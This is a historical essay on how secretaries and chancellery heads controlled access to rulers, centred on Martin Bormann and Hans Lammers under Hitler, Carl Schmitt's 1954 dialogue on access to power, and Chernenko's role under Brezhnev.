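Unlike Poskrebyshev, Martin Bormann had a party machine. By 1943 he ran the Nazi Party's central office, lived at Hitler's headquarters and carried Hitler's orders to the ministers. *Martin Bormann and Adolf Hitler on the Berghof Terrace (1942)*, in German History in Documents and Images, says that he "completely controlled access to Hitler". It also wrongly calls him head of the Reich Chancellery. Hans Heinrich Lammers held that post, a career jurist whose office was supposed to handle business between Hitler and the government. Bormann pushed him aside. Lammers described at Nuremberg how Bormann had done it, though he had good reason there to play down his own influence.

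### From Hess's office to Hitler's headquarters

In April 1933 Hitler made his private secretary, Rudolf Hess, his deputy for party affairs. According to *Partei-Kanzlei (Bestand)*, the German Federal Archives' guide to the papers of Hess's office, Hess's weakness suited Hitler. In 1932 Gregor Strasser had briefly seemed likely to become a general secretary of the party with his own power base. Hess was devoted to Hitler and had no following, so he was unlikely to become a second Strasser.

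Bormann, who had been running the party's relief fund, became Hess's chief of staff in July 1933, when the staff numbered two or three men. The office grew by gaining rights to be consulted. In July 1934 Hitler issued an unpublished order that gave Hess a say on every draft law, and in September 1935 he let Hess comment on the appointment and promotion of civil servants. Hess's staff usually used the time allowed for comment to ask the local party about the candidate's politics.

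Meanwhile Bormann made himself personally useful to Hitler. He managed Hitler's private funds, oversaw the conversion of Hitler's house on the Obersalzberg, a mountain in the Bavarian Alps, into the Berghof, and travelled with him constantly during the war. He took care to build up his position as Hitler's subordinate and never to appear his equal.

In May 1941 Hess flew to Britain on a peace mission he had undertaken on his own initiative. On 12 May Hitler renamed Hess's office the Party Chancellery, put it directly under himself and left Bormann in charge. By the end of the month Bormann had a minister's powers and all of Hess's rights, though not his title. An ordinance of January 1942 made him the only channel through which the party could take part in legislation or deal with the highest state authorities on questions of principle. It expressly forbade direct contact. Lammers signed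 it with Bormann. On 12 April 1943 Hitler gave Bormann the title of Secretary to the Führer.

The new title made official what Bormann was already doing. The Bundesarchiv guide attributes his power to his two roles together, as head of the party's coordinating office and as Hitler's constant companion, and gives more weight to the second. The party's central leadership stayed weak under him and never became anything like a communist Politburo. His legal department consisted largely of civil servants on transfer from the ministries, who often helped their old ministries get what they wanted from the party. If the guide is right, a man who ran the same office from Munich, without a place at Hitler's headquarters, would have had much less power.

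### Rival chancelleries and no cabinet

Besides the chancelleries of Lammers and Bormann, Hitler had a Presidential Chancellery, which he took over when President Hindenburg died in 1934, and a Chancellery of the Führer under Philipp Bouhler, which handled petitions and pleas for clemency from party members. Nobody drew clear boundaries between the four offices, and Hitler could take business to whichever one raised the fewest difficulties.

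Hitler bypassed Lammers when he authorised the murder of psychiatric patients. Lammers described the episode at the main Nuremberg trial on 8 April 1946, in testimony published by Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project. He said he spoke against the killings when Hitler first proposed them in the autumn of 1939. When Hitler insisted, Lammers said that they needed a law and drafted one. Hitler neither approved the draft nor quite rejected it, and instead gave the authority to Bouhler and a doctor, Karl Brandt.

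The cabinet had by then stopped meeting. Lammers dated its last working session to November 1937, when it discussed a draft penal code. In February 1938 Hitler called the ministers together once more, but only to inform them of changes in the government. Lammers drafted a decree that would have let them meet once or twice a month under Hermann Göring, the commander of the air force, but Hitler turned it down. Lammers then suggested a regular evening of beer and conversation. Hitler answered that this was his own affair and that he would arrange it on his next visit to Berlin, but he never did.

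Neither of the two bodies that might have replaced the cabinet did so. The Ministerial Council for the Defence of the Reich, founded in August 1939, met until December and after that circulated its decrees in writing. A secret cabinet council, founded in 1938 to advise Hitler on foreign policy, never met.

At cabinet meetings, a minister could speak to Hitler without an appointment, and his colleagues heard the answer. Without these meetings, he needed either an audience or someone to speak for him, and he could not easily find out what Hitler had told the others. Hitler did meet the Gauleiters, the party's regional bosses, as a group, and he told them his plans and gave them instructions. Many of them also held state posts and were nominally subordinate to the ministers, yet they knew more than the ministers did. When a Gauleiter claimed to have orders from Hitler, Lammers said, a minister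 had no reliable way of checking. Lammers constantly had to find out what Hitler had actually ordered. He was talking about Gauleiters, but a minister who received an order from Bormann must often have had the same problem.

The cabinet stopped meeting while Bormann was still working for Hess, so he did not create this situation. Hitler himself told Lammers that meetings of ministers had to end because they might produce an atmosphere he would not like. Bormann passed on a harsher version, in which Hitler had said that the ministers could become a "defeatist club", a phrase Lammers never heard Hitler use. Few of Bormann's messages can be compared with what Hitler told the recipient directly, but in this case the substance was the same.

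### How Bormann displaced Lammers

Lammers gave his fullest account on 7 September 1948, as a defendant in the Ministries Case, the American trial of senior officials. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 11* contains it.

Bormann saw Hitler every day, while Lammers saw him only at long intervals. In 1946 Lammers said these intervals were six to eight weeks and that he saw Hitler two or three times a year, or ten at the most. Even if Lammers saw him ten times a year, Bormann would have seen him on about thirty-five times as many days.

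Bormann could also hold up Lammers's business without consulting Hitler. Every draft law had to state that the party had agreed to it, and Lammers needed the party's approval for most of the matters that Hitler gave him to settle. The two chancelleries were formally equal, but Lammers said that the head of the Party Chancellery gradually became a kind of superior.

Until 1943 Lammers still handled a small amount of business in which the party had no say. He lost it when Bormann became Secretary to the Führer. Hitler ordered Lammers to submit through Bormann everything that he could not report in person. Then Lammers had to send Bormann a list in advance of the items he meant to raise, and Bormann, who saw Hitler daily, could give his own view first. Finally Bormann claimed the right to hand Lammers's reports to Hitler himself, and Hitler agreed. If a matter interested Bormann, he usually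 sat in when Lammers reported on it. Lammers found it hard to speak frankly in front of him, especially about the party.

Bormann could now also send Hitler's instructions straight to the ministers. He did this with the most important matters and left the ones he disliked to Lammers.

In testimony on 9 April 1946, which appears in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*, Lammers described dealing with Hitler through Bormann. Questions that needed Hitler's decision went to him in writing through Bormann, who then sent Lammers a message saying what Hitler had decided. Lammers could no longer argue ministers' cases, by which he meant their complaints, protests and differences of opinion. These now reached Hitler either on paper, with nobody to speak for them, or aloud in front of Bormann.

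By this account, Bormann held all four of a gatekeeper's powers over the civil government and could use them without lying or losing a document. The advance list alone would have given him a large advantage over a man who came every six weeks.

Lammers had been a gatekeeper too. He had his own name written into decrees so that ministers would have to go through him, partly to keep business away from the Party Chancellery and partly to stop ministers from presenting Hitler with accomplished facts. He also changed Hitler's orders before passing them on. He told the court that when Bormann handed him a decision, he reworded it where he could, without straying too far from the contents, so that the ministries would find it at least acceptable. The ministries then had some room to depart from it themselves. This is the plainest admission in the testimony that anyone reworded Hitler's orders, and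 Lammers presumably thought it would help his defence.

### Why Hitler preferred the party channel

Lammers often complained to Hitler about his treatment. Hitler would promise to follow the regular procedure and then usually ignore it. Lammers concluded that Hitler preferred to work through the party because it was "more convenient to him" and raised fewer objections.

If this is true, Hitler chose his gatekeeper and had a fair idea of what Bormann was like. He had heard the case against Bormann from the man with the most to lose. He approved each step Bormann took against Lammers, and could have reversed any of them. He also liked to keep his subordinates uninformed. Government offices displayed his standing order that nobody should learn anything he did not need to know, more than he needed to know, or sooner than he needed to know it. Hitler created new posts that reduced his ministers'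 powers, and Lammers thought this was probably deliberate.

A ruler may choose a gatekeeper freely and still come under his control. If he picks a secretary because the secretary spares him objections, he will also hear fewer objections to the secretary. But Lammers's remark fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that Bormann kept out what Hitler did not want to hear.

Mommsen (2000), in *The Dissolution of the Third Reich*, suggests another reason for keeping visitors away. He writes that by 1943 and 1944, government decisions could have any continuity only if Hitler was shielded from outside advisers. A gatekeeper to a changeable ruler may be protecting the ruler's settled aims from his passing moods or pursuing the gatekeeper's own aims, and an outsider could not tell which.

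### Who reached Hitler without Bormann

Several of the most powerful men in Germany did not depend on Bormann. Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS and the police, normally got his orders for the police directly from Hitler rather than from Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister and nominally Himmler's superior.

Himmler did not need Bormann to deal with Hitler about the murder of the Jews either. Lammers said that when he asked Hitler about the "final solution" in 1942, Hitler confirmed that he had ordered Himmler to evacuate the Jews and said that he wanted no further reports on the subject during the war. Lammers's claim that he heard only of evacuations is hard to believe, because one of his own senior officials, Friedrich Wilhelm Kritzinger, had attended the Wannsee Conference that January. But Lammers had no obvious motive to invent the claim that Hitler himself refused to discuss the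 subject.

Himmler could also settle things with ministers directly. In September 1942 he agreed with Otto Thierack, the new minister of justice, that the police should take over the punishment of Poles, Jews and others from the courts. On 17 September 1948, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 11*, Lammers testified that Himmler and Thierack had deliberately kept this from him. The prosecution pointed to two pencilled words on the record of the meeting, which it took as a sign that someone had informed him. Lammers conceded that one of his officials had told him of the meeting and that Thierack later told him of the agreement. In November 1942 Thierack wrote to Bormann about the transfer of these cases and sent Lammers a copy for information, which suggests that he thought Bormann was the one worth writing to.

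Albert Speer, the armaments minister, owed much of his power to his personal access to Hitler, and Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, could put long memoranda before him. Mommsen writes that in 1944 both Bormann and Goebbels feared that Speer would outflank them and gain decisive influence. Bormann's fear suggests that he could not keep Speer away from Hitler.

The generals had routine access to Hitler, who had taken command of the army himself and put nearly all his energy into the fighting in the east. Lammers never attended a military conference. Bormann had most control over the day-to-day business of domestic government, which Hitler neglected. Bormann's control of access was therefore weakest on the questions Hitler cared about most and the decisions that most affected the course of the war.

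Papers could also reach Hitler through his personal staff. In May 1942 Lammers wrote to one of Hitler's adjutants to ask for a memorandum by Curt Rothenberger, a senior judge in Hamburg, on reforming the courts. The reply of 7 June, printed in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume III*, came from another adjutant, Albert Bormann. He was Martin's younger brother, and by most accounts the two were not on speaking terms. So a provincial judge had got his ideas to Hitler's staff, and the head of the Reich Chancellery had to ask them for a copy. That August Hitler ordered a reform of the justice system and appointed Rothenberger Thierack's deputy. The letter does not show whether Martin Bormann knew of the memorandum, but it does show that someone else at headquarters was handling papers on important questions.

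Hitler's lieutenants never managed to act together against him. In the interview *Why the Nazis didn't surrender*, the historian Ian Kershaw points out that Italy had a king and a Fascist Grand Council, which met in July 1943 and brought Mussolini down. Hitler, by contrast, had ruled out a party senate. Each lieutenant could see Hitler and try to turn him against the others, which probably did as much as any secretary to keep them dependent on him.

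### The Committee of Three, 1943

In January 1943, while the Red Army was destroying the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad, Hitler set up the Committee of Three to find more men and resources for the war. Its members were Lammers for the state, Bormann for the party and Wilhelm Keitel, the chief of the armed forces high command. All three were gatekeepers of a sort, and together they handled much of the business between Hitler and his government. If control of access gave control of decisions, the committee should have been powerful.

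The committee achieved very little. The online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG) records that it met eleven times between January and August and ran into resistance from Hitler's ministers. The committee wanted to take staff and powers from their departments, but it needed Hitler to overrule them, and he was unwilling. Mommsen writes that Hitler timidly avoided any basic reform of the leadership because he feared opposition from lower-level leaders and damage to his own prestige. Bormann could use his control of access to delay a minister's complaint for weeks, but that control was little help when the committee wanted Hitler to impose something unpopular.

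Goebbels and Speer succeeded through open argument where the committee had failed. In the summer of 1944 Speer sent Hitler a memorandum in which he blamed the committee for inefficiency and asked for a single strong figure to take charge at home. Goebbels backed him in *Das Reich*, a widely read weekly, and claimed that the public overwhelmingly agreed. Speer wrote a second memorandum proposing Goebbels for the job, and Goebbels sent in about fifty pages of his own. On 22 July, two days after the bomb plot against Hitler, the leadership met to discuss the proposal. Bormann, Lammers and Keitel all endorsed Goebbels, who asked for a unanimous vote, and nobody dared to object. Hitler gave in and appointed Goebbels plenipotentiary for total war on 25 July.

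The newspaper article was a clever move because Goebbels knew that Hitler worried about his prestige, and a show of public approval helped to remove that worry in a way that no private audience could have. Bormann lost less than one might expect, since Goebbels's new powers did not allow him to give orders to the party or the armed forces.

### Looking for a decision that filtering changed

Lammers had every reason to discredit Bormann, but in his testimony he names no decision that Bormann changed by keeping something from Hitler. Mommsen does not name one either. An example may still turn up. A paper that a secretary successfully withholds leaves little trace, and Lammers could not know what became of the complaints he was no longer allowed to present.

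Complaints that did reach Hitler seldom moved him. Frick protested through Lammers that Himmler disregarded him in running the police. Hitler replied that Frick should not interfere with Himmler too much, since Himmler was looking after the police very well. In August 1943 Frick had Lammers tell Hitler that he wanted to retire and did not want to become Reich Protector of Bohemia and Moravia, in occupied Czechoslovakia. He repeated this to Lammers just before seeing Hitler alone, an opportunity other ministers longed for. At that meeting Hitler persuaded him to accept the post.

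Alfred Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied Soviet territories, looks like a better candidate. He struggled to get access to Hitler and last saw him at the end of 1943, while Erich Koch, his insubordinate deputy in Ukraine, had Bormann's support. Bormann may well have tilted their dispute in Koch's favour. But Lammers indicates that Hitler dealt with the quarrel himself, told the two men to cooperate and thought Koch was right. Koch's brutality in Ukraine was close to what Hitler had wanted in the east from the start, so a fairer hearing for Rosenberg would probably have changed little. Stalin similarly kept his farm policy in 1952 after honest letters about the farms reached him.

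Bormann's own record is more direct evidence against capture. According to Mommsen, Hitler rejected almost all the reforms that Bormann and Goebbels proposed. Bormann and Himmler also failed to get Hitler to withdraw his choice of Göring as successor, even though the air force's defeats had badly damaged Göring's standing. If Bormann had controlled Hitler's decisions, he would have removed Göring, his most senior rival, long before 1945.

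Bormann was more successful in extending the party's power. In 1944 he pressed the army to let party officials lead the new people's militia, the Volkssturm, at the expense of Himmler, who kept only operations and equipment. He also pushed to place political officers in the armed forces. These changes suited Bormann, and they suited Hitler because he believed that Germany would win through unity of will and that the party embodied it. In such cases Bormann was pushing for something Hitler already wanted, and better information about the party officials' military incompetence might not have changed Hitler's mind.

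Like Poskrebyshev, Bormann had the most power over people who needed access to the dictator. He decided which ministers mattered and how long they waited, and he could ruin a man's career by keeping him away from Hitler.

### Göring's telegram, April 1945

Bormann finally got rid of Göring in the last week of Hitler's life by showing Hitler a message and telling him what it meant.

A 1941 decree made Göring Hitler's successor, and also his deputy if Hitler lost his freedom of action. On 22 April 1945, as the Red Army entered Berlin, Hitler announced that he would stay in the city and die there. Göring was in Bavaria. According to DW's *Nazi document sold* (2015), he heard that Hitler was in a bunker and wanted to turn the country over to him. He consulted several people about the decree, including Lammers, and they agreed that it applied if Hitler could no longer govern.

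On 23 April Göring telegraphed to ask whether he should take over. He wrote that if he had no answer by ten that night, he would assume Hitler had lost his freedom of action and would treat the conditions of the decree as fulfilled. The English text in WW2DB's *Telegram from Göring to Hitler file photo [24402]* ends with a blessing and the hope that Hitler would still leave Berlin and join Göring.

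Bormann would have gained nothing by hiding this telegram, because he needed Hitler to reply with a refusal. Göring had arranged for silence to count as consent, and without a reply he would have declared himself head of the Reich at ten o'clock under Hitler's own decree.

Bormann therefore argued that Göring was attempting a coup. According to an account reposted on RallyPoint (2017), which draws on Speer's recollections, Goebbels agreed. Walther Hewel, the foreign minister's liaison at headquarters, defended Göring, pointing out that the bunker's communications could fail at any moment and leave nobody in command. Hitler had the full text and heard both interpretations. He flew into a rage only when he learned of further messages in which Göring had mentioned the decree to others. On 25 April he telegraphed Göring, accusing him of high treason and offering him the chance to resign.

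Bormann's argument succeeded this time because he had a document to support it. Göring had set a deadline of a few hours and had written to other people about taking power. Hitler's isolation also helped. Göring was some 500 kilometres away, so Hitler could not question him face to face, and few people left in the bunker would speak up for him. Tiberius's absence from Rome had similarly helped Sejanus's accusations against Agrippina. But isolation alone had not been enough. Bormann had been at Hitler's side for years, with better access than anyone, and Hitler had still refused to drop Göring until Göring sent something that Bormann could call treason.

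Bormann also ordered the SS on the Obersalzberg to arrest Göring. Hitler may not have known the order's exact wording, but he confirmed its purpose. In his political testament, signed on 29 April, he expelled Göring from the party, along with Himmler, whose secret approach to the Western Allies he had learned of from a foreign news report. The testament named Bormann party minister in the next government, but he died three days later while trying to get out of Berlin.

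## The first explanations: Nuremberg testimony and Carl Schmitt, 1945–1954

Much of the early picture of Bormann as the hidden ruler of Germany came from men who were on trial or expected to be. They could blame him with little risk of contradiction, because he had vanished in Berlin in May 1945. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg tried him in his absence and sentenced him to death in October 1946. His remains turned up only in 1972.

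### What Lammers, Göring and Speer stood to gain

Lammers had reason to appear unimportant at Nuremberg. His office had handled Hitler's laws and decrees, so the less he had seen of Hitler, the less he could have known about or prevented.

Göring took credit in court for helping to build the dictatorship, but he told the tribunal in March 1946 that Bormann had gained the decisive influence on Hitler during the war and that this influence had been disastrous. This account let Göring go on professing loyalty to Hitler and explain his own fall from favour without mentioning the air force's defeats. He also had a grudge against Bormann, who had ordered his arrest.

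Speer accepted a share of the leaders' general responsibility but denied that he had known the worst. Portraying Hitler's court as full of schemers, with Bormann the most sinister, made him look better, because he claimed to have cared only about production. Historians have since shown that Speer concealed his part in evicting Jews from their flats in Berlin, so his word alone is weak evidence on anything that affected his reputation.

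Three witnesses who agree are usually better than one, but these three had all lost ground to the same man, and two of them sat in the same dock for most of a year. The documents of the time are better evidence. Lammers could hardly have invented Bormann's formal powers, since he had signed the ordinance of January 1942 himself. His testimony in the Nuremberg Trials Project's transcripts is also fairly restrained. A man inventing a scapegoat would probably have named some terrible decision that Bormann had extracted from Hitler. (Naming one might, of course, have led the prosecutor to ask what Lammers had done about it.)

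Later historians who worked from the files, including Mommsen, kept most of what the witnesses said about procedure but dropped the idea of a hidden ruler.

### Schmitt as suspect and expert

Carl Schmitt, who turned the problem of access into a general theory, had no first-hand knowledge of Hitler's headquarters. He was one of Germany's best-known constitutional lawyers when he joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and the next year he defended in print Hitler's murder of Ernst Röhm and others. He tried hard to get near Hitler. Pyta and Voigt (2022) write in *Zugang zum Machthaber*, a collection of studies on access to rulers, that he relied on second-rank go-betweens such as the Nazi lawyer Hans Frank, who could not get him in. Hitler, who ruled by talking, openly despised academics who approached him with learned treatises.

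The Americans arrested Schmitt in September 1945. Helmut Quaritsch, who edited Schmitt's *Antworten in Nürnberg* (2000), traces this arrest to Karl Loewenstein, a German law lecturer who had emigrated in 1933 and now advised the American military government. Loewenstein wanted Schmitt punished as a war criminal. Two review panels found no reason to keep him in custody, and he went home in October 1946. On 19 March 1947 the Americans arrested him again at his Berlin flat, and ten days later they took him to the prison at Nuremberg.

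Robert Kempner, an American prosecutor who had been the chief legal adviser to the Prussian police, questioned Schmitt at Nuremberg to find out whether he had laid the intellectual groundwork for a war of aggression. *Carl Schmitt's International Thought and the State* (2021) opens with their meeting on 21 April, where "at stake was a death sentence."

Kempner also gave Schmitt written questions, which he answered in four statements. Two were about his own conduct, one was about Lammers's position, and one was about why the state secretaries, the top civil servants in the ministries, had followed Hitler. EHRI's *Stellungnahmen*, a catalogue entry from a network of Holocaust archives, lists the statement on Lammers as ten typed pages entitled "constitutional remarks on the question put to me". Schmitt dated it 28 April and handed it over the next day, when Kempner questioned him again.

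Schmitt wrote his opinion on Lammers while still under suspicion himself, and he had good reason to make himself useful. The subject also bore directly on Lammers's guilt. Kempner was preparing the case against the ministries, and a chancellery head who controlled access to Hitler would have more to answer for than one who had lost his own access. The tribunal later heard Lammers explain at length how little access he had had, and in 1949 it sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

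Kempner's accounts of these weeks are unreliable. Quaritsch finds that his recollections contradict one another. Telos Press' *Carl Schmitt and Nuremberg* adds that the version of the interrogations Kempner published in 1969 was incomplete and distorted, and that he never acknowledged Schmitt's written statements. But Schmitt had secretly kept shorthand copies, and researchers later found the handwritten originals among Kempner's papers, along with the transcript of another, previously unknown interrogation on 11 April. Historians therefore have much better evidence of what Schmitt wrote than of what the two men thought of each other.

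Schmitt reused what he had written in prison. According to the Carl-Schmitt-Gesellschaft, a society devoted to his work, he apparently passed the piece on the state secretaries round among friends, and in 1950 he published it as an article on the problem of legality. In 1958 he reprinted the Lammers opinion in a volume of essays under the title "Access to the Holder of Power, a Central Problem of Constitutional Law", which broadened a question about one official into one about government in general. By then he had already written his best-known treatment of the theme.

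### The dialogue of 1954

Schmitt's *Gespräch über die Macht und den Zugang zum Machthaber*, or "Conversation on Power and on Access to the Holder of Power", came out in 1954. German radio broadcast the short dialogue several times. A young man questions an older one called C. S., first asking whether he has any power. C. S. says he has none. The young man finds this suspicious, since people without power may resent it, and C. S. suggests there may be a third position, that of a disinterested observer.

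C. S. begins with the origin of power and comes to the antechamber only later. People once thought that power came from nature or from God. If neither is true, he says, it can only come from other people, who obey because they want protection. Their consent gives the ruler power, which he can then use to create consent. Power is therefore more than the sum of the consents behind it, and C. S. also argues that it is independent even of the ruler who holds it.

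A ruler has to eat and sleep, and he falls ill and grows old like anyone else. He can make decisions only from what reaches him, so even the most absolute monarch depends on reports and advisers. He receives a constant stream of news, facts and proposals, some true and some false, and even the cleverest ruler can take in only a tiny fraction of it.

It follows, C. S. says, that whoever reports to the ruler already has a share in his power. It makes no difference whether the informant is a minister who countersigns documents or someone who has won the ruler's ear in a less official way. Rulers who noticed this flew into a rage and looked for other sources, but they only became dependent on someone else. The caliph Harun al-Rashid went round the taverns of Baghdad at night in disguise, and C. S. doubts the quality of what he learned there. Frederick the Great, he says, became so suspicious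 in old age that he spoke frankly only to his valet Fredersdorff, who grew influential, though he stayed loyal. (Schmitt's history is shaky here. Fredersdorff died in 1758, when Frederick was in his mid-forties.)

An antechamber therefore forms around every room where someone holds power, with a corridor that leads to the ruler's ear. Uniformed ministers wait there beside confessors, doctors, secretaries and mistresses, some of them wise and some of them charlatans. A constitution can curb the abuses, and C. S. thinks it should, but it cannot abolish the antechamber.

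The last step of the argument is that the more power one person holds, the more bitterly and silently others fight over the corridor, and the more isolated the ruler becomes. In Grimaldi's translation in *The Solitude of Power* (2019), the corridor lifts him into "a sort of stratosphere", where he is in touch only with those "who indirectly dominate him" and loses contact with everyone he rules.

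Schmitt's first example is Otto von Bismarck's letter of resignation as German chancellor in March 1890. Bismarck disagreed with the young emperor Wilhelm II about many policies, but the letter focused on a point of procedure. He claimed the right to receive anyone he liked in his own house, and denied that the emperor could hear a minister's report unless Bismarck was present. (Bormann later got much the same privilege when he sat in on Lammers's reports.) The second example is Schiller's play *Don Carlos*. A general and a confessor have long controlled access to King Philip II of Spain, until the king orders that the Marquis of Posa may enter unannounced. The confessor whispers to the general that their time is over. Posa's success leads to his death, and Schmitt remarks that we do not know what Posa would have done to the other two if he had kept his place.

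The rest of the dialogue discusses whether power is evil and the atomic bomb. Near the end, C. S. says he would urge anyone drafting a constitution to consider the problem of access, so that they would not mistake organising a government for a routine job.

### From dependence to domination

Schmitt's first step is sound, because no ruler has time to read everything sent to him. Elected leaders face the same limit, and Schmitt himself says that corridors form wherever people have power over others, on any scale. Pyta and Voigt mention the West German chancellor Ludwig Erhard, whose head of chancellery, Ludger Westrick, soon had more influence over Erhard than Erhard had over him.

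The second step is less secure because "a share in power" can mean either affecting what a ruler does or also choosing the direction of that effect. The party secretary who wrote to Stalin about bread in Ryazan affected what he did but could not steer him, and a clerk who must forward every report has no more choice than she had. An informant can steer a ruler only if the informant has some freedom to leave things out and the ruler does not take the omissions into account, a condition that economists later modelled.

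*In the Antechamber of Power* (2023) places Schmitt with Schiller, Kafka and Walter Benjamin among writers who imagined power as divided from the start. It contrasts them with the sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin, who had called sovereignty indivisible. Schmitt's dialogue fits that description well, but the division can be very unequal. Wilhelm I of Germany and his wife, the empress Augusta, exchanged nearly 5,800 letters, and he deliberately consulted her on politics. Pyta and Voigt note that he still did not follow her advice on the war with France in 1870 or on becoming emperor the following January.

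Schmitt claimed that the antechamber thickens as power becomes more concentrated. This is true in the sense that more people seek access when one man decides everything, but it does not follow that a few of them will control access. Stalin still had a stream of visitors at the height of his power, and his circle shrank only in old age.

Wilhelm II had much less power than Stalin, but his case shows even more clearly how much access depends on a ruler's habits. He travelled constantly, spending weeks each year on his yacht, where he could not escape his guests, and staying on the estates of one friend after another. Pyta and Voigt argue that he therefore received so much conflicting advice that he could not form a coherent view, and he soon forgot most of it. His most important interventions came in late autumn and winter, when he was at home in Berlin or Potsdam and met officials who could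 act on them. They conclude that courtiers can steer a ruler only if he is accessible in just a few places. If so, a gatekeeper should care more about where the ruler lives than about how much power he has, which would fit Sejanus's wish to get Tiberius out of Rome.

The last step of Schmitt's argument, that the people around an isolated ruler become his indirect masters, is the weakest, because a ruler can also arrange his isolation for his own benefit. Bismarck did so at Varzin, his estate in Pomerania, nine hours' journey from Berlin. A son and a son-in-law kept unwanted visitors away, and Bismarck collected information from the guests who were admitted. He could stay away from the capital for weeks without losing his monopoly on the main decisions.

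Grimaldi makes a related objection from political philosophy. He compares Schmitt's ruler and antechamber with Hegel's master and servant, in which the master comes to depend on the servant who does his work. He argues that Schmitt treats all power as domination, so that in Schmitt's account anyone who depends on another person must be dominated by them. Grimaldi sees no harm in mutual dependence in itself, but thinks it turns into a struggle when each side tries to oppress the other.

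The people in the antechamber also don't act as one body. Schmitt describes them as locked in a desperate fight, but then writes as if they jointly ruled the man they were fighting over. Rivals have reasons to expose one another's omissions. The diplomat Philipp zu Eulenburg was Wilhelm II's closest friend and for ten years his most important adviser on appointments. He used this position to promote another friend, Bernhard von Bülow, who became foreign secretary in 1897 and later chancellor. Bülow, a brilliant public speaker with allies across the political parties, then became more influential than Eulenburg, who had little to rely on besides the emperor's affection.

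Emperor Wilhelm was extremely dependent on Bülow. When Bülow threatened to resign in 1905, Wilhelm wrote that he himself would not be alive the morning after the resignation letter arrived. But Bülow's own hold had little to do with controlling information, because Wilhelm knew exactly what Bülow was asking of him.

### A theory that suited its author

Schmitt had good reason to want people to believe this. Grimaldi traces the dialogue to the Nuremberg interrogations and reads it partly as a defence. The dialogue mentions Stalin and Roosevelt as men with monstrous power over millions, but never Hitler. If power belongs to those who reach the ruler, then Schmitt, a professor who never reached Hitler, had none. C. S. also says that power is stronger than any individual's goodness or malice, which would make even the people inside the antechamber less responsible.

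The defence does not quite work on Schmitt's own terms. He says that anyone who supplies a ruler with impressions and motives shares in his power, with or without an office. A jurist whose arguments reached Hitler through other people would therefore have shared in Hitler's power without ever having met him. Loewenstein went further and maintained that Schmitt had done more than any other individual to defend the regime. Telos Press replies that Loewenstein and Kempner assumed, without examining the question, that Schmitt's books had shaped Nazi policy. The reply is fair about influence, since nobody has shown that Hitler did anything differently because of Schmitt. But it does not answer the objection to Schmitt's 1934 article, which told the public that a series of murders was lawful. The Americans released Schmitt in May 1947 without charging him.

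Schmitt's argument could be sound whatever he hoped to gain from it. Tacitus, who had no prosecutor to satisfy, had already seen what a minister could gain by controlling an emperor's visitors and letters. Still, Schmitt's motive suggests which of his claims to check most carefully. He gained little from the obvious point that rulers depend on reports, but a good deal from the claim that the people in the antechamber dominate the ruler, for which he offers very little evidence. Fredersdorff stayed loyal, Bismarck lost his job after demanding control of access to the ruler, and Posa persuaded the king by speaking to him frankly. In the dialogue, Schmitt describes no real ruler who, because somebody had kept the facts from him, made a decision he would otherwise have rejected.

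## Gatekeepers of ailing rulers: Brezhnev, Mao and Bouteflika, 1965–2019

If a gatekeeper ever controlled a ruler just by keeping facts from him, the ruler was probably ill. Stalin could send for the original of a letter, and Hitler could listen to Hewel argue against Bormann, but a man who can barely read, speak or sit through a meeting needs others to read and talk for him and has few ways of checking what they tell him. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union until November 1982, though his health had been failing since the mid-1970s. Mao Zedong ruled China until he died in September 1976, by which time he could barely speak. Abdelaziz Bouteflika remained president of Algeria for six years after a stroke in 2013.

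### Chernenko and the General Department

Konstantin Chernenko ran the General Department of the Soviet party's Central Committee from 1965 to 1982, nearly all of Brezhnev's time in power. The department had taken over from Poskrebyshev's Special Sector and still followed its working principles in the 1980s. Zakharova, summarising Rosenfeldt, writes that everything meant for the Central Committee, the Politburo or the other party departments went through it. Its staff also "corrected" the shorthand records of Central Committee meetings so freely that the final text had little to do with what the speakers had said, and anyone who missed a meeting would have learned about it from that text.

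Chernenko therefore controlled the flow of papers and probably had some say in how and when decisions went out, but he had much less control over who spoke to Brezhnev. Brezhnev's personal assistants briefed him on many subjects and had their own contacts among ministers, army commanders, diplomats and writers. Rosenfeldt credits these assistants with setting the general agenda of Politburo meetings. KGB head Yuri Andropov, defence minister Dmitry Ustinov and foreign minister Andrei Gromyko also dealt with Brezhnev directly.

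The gravest decision of Brezhnev's last years, to invade Afghanistan, came from Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko. In March 1979 the Politburo had decided against sending troops. Early in December Andropov wrote Brezhnev a personal letter warning that the Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, might turn to the West. On 12 December Brezhnev and a few colleagues approved the measures the three men proposed. Chernenko, the gatekeeper, wrote out the resolution by hand, calling the country only "A" for secrecy, but he seems to have acted only as a clerk. Brezhnev changed course because the three men, who had their own access to him, argued for it.

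### Friendship or paper flow?

Chernenko got his jobs handling paperwork through his friendship with Brezhnev. This weakens the usual reading of his career, in which his later rise to general secretary shows that whoever handles a leader's paperwork ends up with power. According to Archontology, a reference site on office-holders, the two met in Moldavia, where Chernenko ran the party's propaganda department from 1948 to 1956. Brezhnev brought him to Moscow in 1956. When Brezhnev became the Soviet head of state in 1960, Chernenko took charge of the chancellery there, and after Brezhnev took over the party, he gave Chernenko the General Department.

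Chernenko then waited eleven years for real promotion. He became a party secretary in March 1976, a candidate member of the Politburo in October 1977 and a full member in November 1978. He had been Brezhnev's friend and handled his papers for years, so neither explains why he rose then. But Brezhnev's health had declined, and a sick man has more use for an old friend who can sort his papers without tiring him. Daily contact over those papers probably helped Chernenko, since Nikolai Shchelokov, the interior minister and another friend from Moldavia, never reached the Politburo.

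In March 1982 foreign diplomats believed that Chernenko increasingly wielded influence behind the scenes, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, but they were guessing from outside. Better evidence came that November, when Brezhnev died and the Politburo chose Andropov to succeed him, although Chernenko still had seventeen years' knowledge of the party's files. If Chernenko's power had come mainly from controlling documents, it should have lasted more than a day or two after his friend's death.

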